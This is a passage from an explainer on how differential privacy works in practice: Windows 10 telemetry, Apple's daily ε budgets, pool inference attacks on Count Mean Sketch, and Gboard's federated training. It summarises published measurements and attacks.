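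This coarse rounding still preserves the average. If everybody uses the app for 90 minutes out of 360, a quarter of the devices have thresholds of 90 minutes or less and round up to 360, while the rest round down to zero, so the average is still 90. Ding and colleagues prove that the rounding adds no error beyond that of the random bits. Rounding also handles the age example, because a device's rounded age changes only once, on a day that depends on its secret threshold.

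The long-term guarantee is narrower than ordinary differential privacy because it makes devices hard to tell apart only if their rounded values change on the same days. Its ε also grows with the number of different rounded values a device uses. When the bit changes, the collector learns for certain that the owner's behaviour changed, though not how.

Windows 10 therefore also flipped each bit with probability 20% before sending it, once every six hours. The stored bits had an ε of 1. Ding and colleagues state that the flipping lowers the ε of a single report to 0.686, but their formula gives 0.57 for these settings, a slightly stronger privacy guarantee. The flips hide the exact moment of a change only within a narrow window. Moving the change by one report alters the probability of what the collector sees by a factor of up to 4, and moving it by four reports, or one day, alters it by a factor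 of up to 256. A lasting change soon becomes visible because each report uses new random flips, which average out.

Ding and colleagues used 31 days of data on two apps from 3 million users to check how many people would share a pattern. For each app, more than 2 million users had a rounded value that never changed. Between 1% and 5% of users shared their pattern with at most one other user. The collector could recognise these people as irregular users, even though the random bits concealed what they had done.

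### A budget that starts again every day

Apple announced in 2016 that it would use differential privacy, but did not say how much privacy loss it allowed. Tang, Korolova and colleagues determined the amount by decompiling the software, watching it run and changing its configuration files (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017).

| Data | ε per record | Records allowed per day | ε per day |
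|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

*Settings in macOS 10.12.3, from Tang and colleagues.*

The software renewed this allowance every day, carried over any unused part, and set no lifetime limit. A user who typed no emoji for 20 days and then typed two in each of ten languages could send 20 records within two days. The permitted privacy loss over a year totaled 5,840. The feature for app links did not yet work on the Mac, so the actual maximum there was 6 per day. On iPhones with iOS 10.1.1 the daily maximum was 14, and a test version of iOS 11 raised the permitted daily loss by at least 29.

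These figures are limits on what Apple's software could send in 2016 and 2017, not measurements of what it sent. Tang and colleagues praised several safeguards, including a hard-coded maximum of ε = 2 per record. Apple disputed their findings and said its system gave far more protection. Apple did not transmit user or device identifiers with the reports, so they would be hard to link. But that protection depends on trusting Apple, which local noise is supposed to make unnecessary.

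A daily budget suits a secret that belongs to one day, such as a single word typed on Tuesday, better than a permanent trait, because each day's reports can leak more about the same trait, up to that day's budget. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, March 2025) is the final advice on judging privacy claims from NIST, the US standards institute. Anyone using a daily ε to assess the risk to a permanent trait needs to know how many days the collection will last.

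### Inferring preferences from Apple-style reports

*Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues, 2023) tested what an observer could learn by linking a user's reports. The attack, first presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, targets Count Mean Sketch, a method that Apple used for emoji and for websites visited in its Safari browser.

The device converts an emoji or website into a row of 1,024 bits, exactly one of which is 1, then flips each bit independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). About 122 bits flip when ε = 4, and about 18 when ε = 8. Gadotti and colleagues took Apple's settings to be ε = 4 for emoji and ε = 8 for websites. They cite Tang and colleagues for these values, but Tang and colleagues measured an ε of 1 or 2 per record.

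The attacker sorts the possible items into groups, such as news sites by political leaning or emoji by skin tone. For each group, the attacker calculates how likely the whole series of noisy reports would be if the user preferred that group, then chooses the group that makes the reports most likely. This doesn't require identifying any single website correctly. Adding log-likelihood ratios over model updates works on the same principle.

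The news sites fell into five political groups, from left to right. The simulated users sent one report per day, and each ε in the table applies to a single report.

| Reports observed | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 90 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 180 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

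*Success in inferring which group of news sites a user prefers, from Gadotti and colleagues. The score averages the share of correct guesses over every cut-off, from guessing for all users to guessing only for those the attacker is surest about. Chance is 0.20.*

At ε = 8, three months of reports revealed almost as much as the unprotected browsing data. At ε = 0.1, the attack was still no better than chance after 180 reports, even though the ε values of those reports add up to 18, a total that guarantees almost no privacy.

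The scores probably overstate the danger to a typical person, because the simulated users made half their visits, on average, to the 60 news sites. Gadotti and colleagues had drawn each user's interest in news evenly from the whole range. With ε = 8 and 90 reports, the attack was right 91% of the time for users who made a fifth of their visits to these sites and strongly favoured one group, and 25% of the time for users who made less than 1% of their visits there. The attacker can tell reliable guesses from unreliable ones, because the confidence the attack calculated for each guess closely matched how often such guesses were correct.

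Skin tone was harder to infer, with six groups of 228 emoji each and ε = 4. An attacker who knew each emoji's popularity guessed correctly for 29% of users after 7 reports and 64% after 180, compared with 17% by chance. An attacker without that knowledge guessed correctly for 19% and 31%. The company collecting the reports can estimate each emoji's popularity from all users' noisy reports, since that is the purpose of collecting them.

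Gadotti and colleagues also applied the noise to real emoji from about 18,000 Twitter users. The attack correctly inferred skin tone for more than half of them after only seven reports. They compared this result with random guessing. But an attacker with no reports could guess the most common skin tone for every user, so it is unclear how much the reports added.

Lowering ε would stop the attack but also make the statistics much less accurate. In a simulation with 100 million reports, the average error in a website's estimated popularity was 19% at ε = 8, 40% at ε = 4 and 175% at ε = 1.

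### Federated training in Gboard

In Gboard, the repeated reports are model updates. Google began testing federated learning there in 2017 but had no formal differential privacy guarantee until 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). The first model with such a guarantee predicted the next word for people typing in Spanish. Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) described it as, to Google's knowledge, the first production neural network trained directly on user data to be announced with a formal guarantee.

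*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives guarantees for about twenty more models. The models were trained with DP-FTRL, the training method with correlated noise, on at least 6,500 phones per round. A phone had to wait between two and six days before it could contribute again.

| Next-word model | Rounds | Most updates from one phone | Minimum gap in rounds | Total ρ | Limit, took part or not | Limit, one owner or another |
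|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 530 | 8 | 54 | 1.86 | 83% | 97% |
| English, US | 2,800 | 7 | 371 | 1.31 | 79% | 95% |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 3,600 | 3 | 909 | 0.45 | 68% | 83% |
| Spanish, Spain | 1,900 | 3 | 526 | 0.35 | 66% | 80% |
| English, US, with secure aggregation | 1,360 | 2 | 622 | 0.25 | 64% | 76% |

*Settings and ρ from Xu and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated limits on the accuracy of any attacker who sees every version of the shared model.*

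The unit of privacy is everything one device contributes to a model, so the guarantee covers a permanent trait such as gender. But Xu and colleagues define neighbouring datasets by comparing a phone that took part with one that contributed nothing. Replacing a woman's data with a man's can move the updates twice as far as removing her data, which doubles μ and gives the higher limits in the last column. These limits are for the worst case, and gender probably changes what people type far less than the worst case assumes.

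Privacy guarantees are weaker for small populations. Portugal had an estimated 830,000 eligible phones and each round used 6,500, so the gap between a phone's contributions could be at most about 128 rounds. In practice, it fell to 54. Brazil had 16.6 million phones, and none contributed more than three times in 3,600 rounds.

Each ρ covers one model, so the bound on a phone's total privacy loss grows with each model it helps train. A Spanish phone could have contributed to the 2022 next-word model (ρ = 0.81), its 2023 successor (0.35) and a separate model that ranks candidate words (0.89). These values add, so a phone that sent the maximum number of updates to all three would have a total ρ of 2.05, nearly six times the figure for the 2023 model alone. The published guarantees also leave out the privacy loss from choosing training settings, which Xu and colleagues describe as modest.

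Because the noise was central, none of these values limits what the server could learn. For most of the models, the server could briefly access each phone's update separately. Only two of the next-word models, one for US English and one for Spanish, used secure aggregation, which gave the server only exact sums over thousands of phones. Secure aggregation also made training notably slower.

Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, showed why access to separate updates matters. They attacked Gboard's next-word model and recovered, with high accuracy, the words a user had typed, as well as their order. Training in small batches and adding local noise did not prevent this. The attack was a simulation on a method in real use, as was the one by Gadotti and colleagues. Neither paper reports such an attack on actual customers, and Tang and colleagues examined software settings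 but did not attack anyone.

Google has since tried to get better results from fewer private rounds and to restrict what the server can access. Xu and colleagues saved about 1,000 rounds by training first on public web text. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes privacy-preserving synthetic data as another way to improve Gboard's models. The secure-hardware system of September 2026 no longer gives the server a series of updates from each phone.

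Daly and colleagues tested an English model from this system on some of Gboard's users. Its ρ was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model when they calculated both for the same noise method. People typed about as fast as before and corrected the keyboard's suggestions about as often. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The limits on participation still affect the guarantee, because the secure hardware can use the same phone's data in several rounds, and each use influences the shared model.
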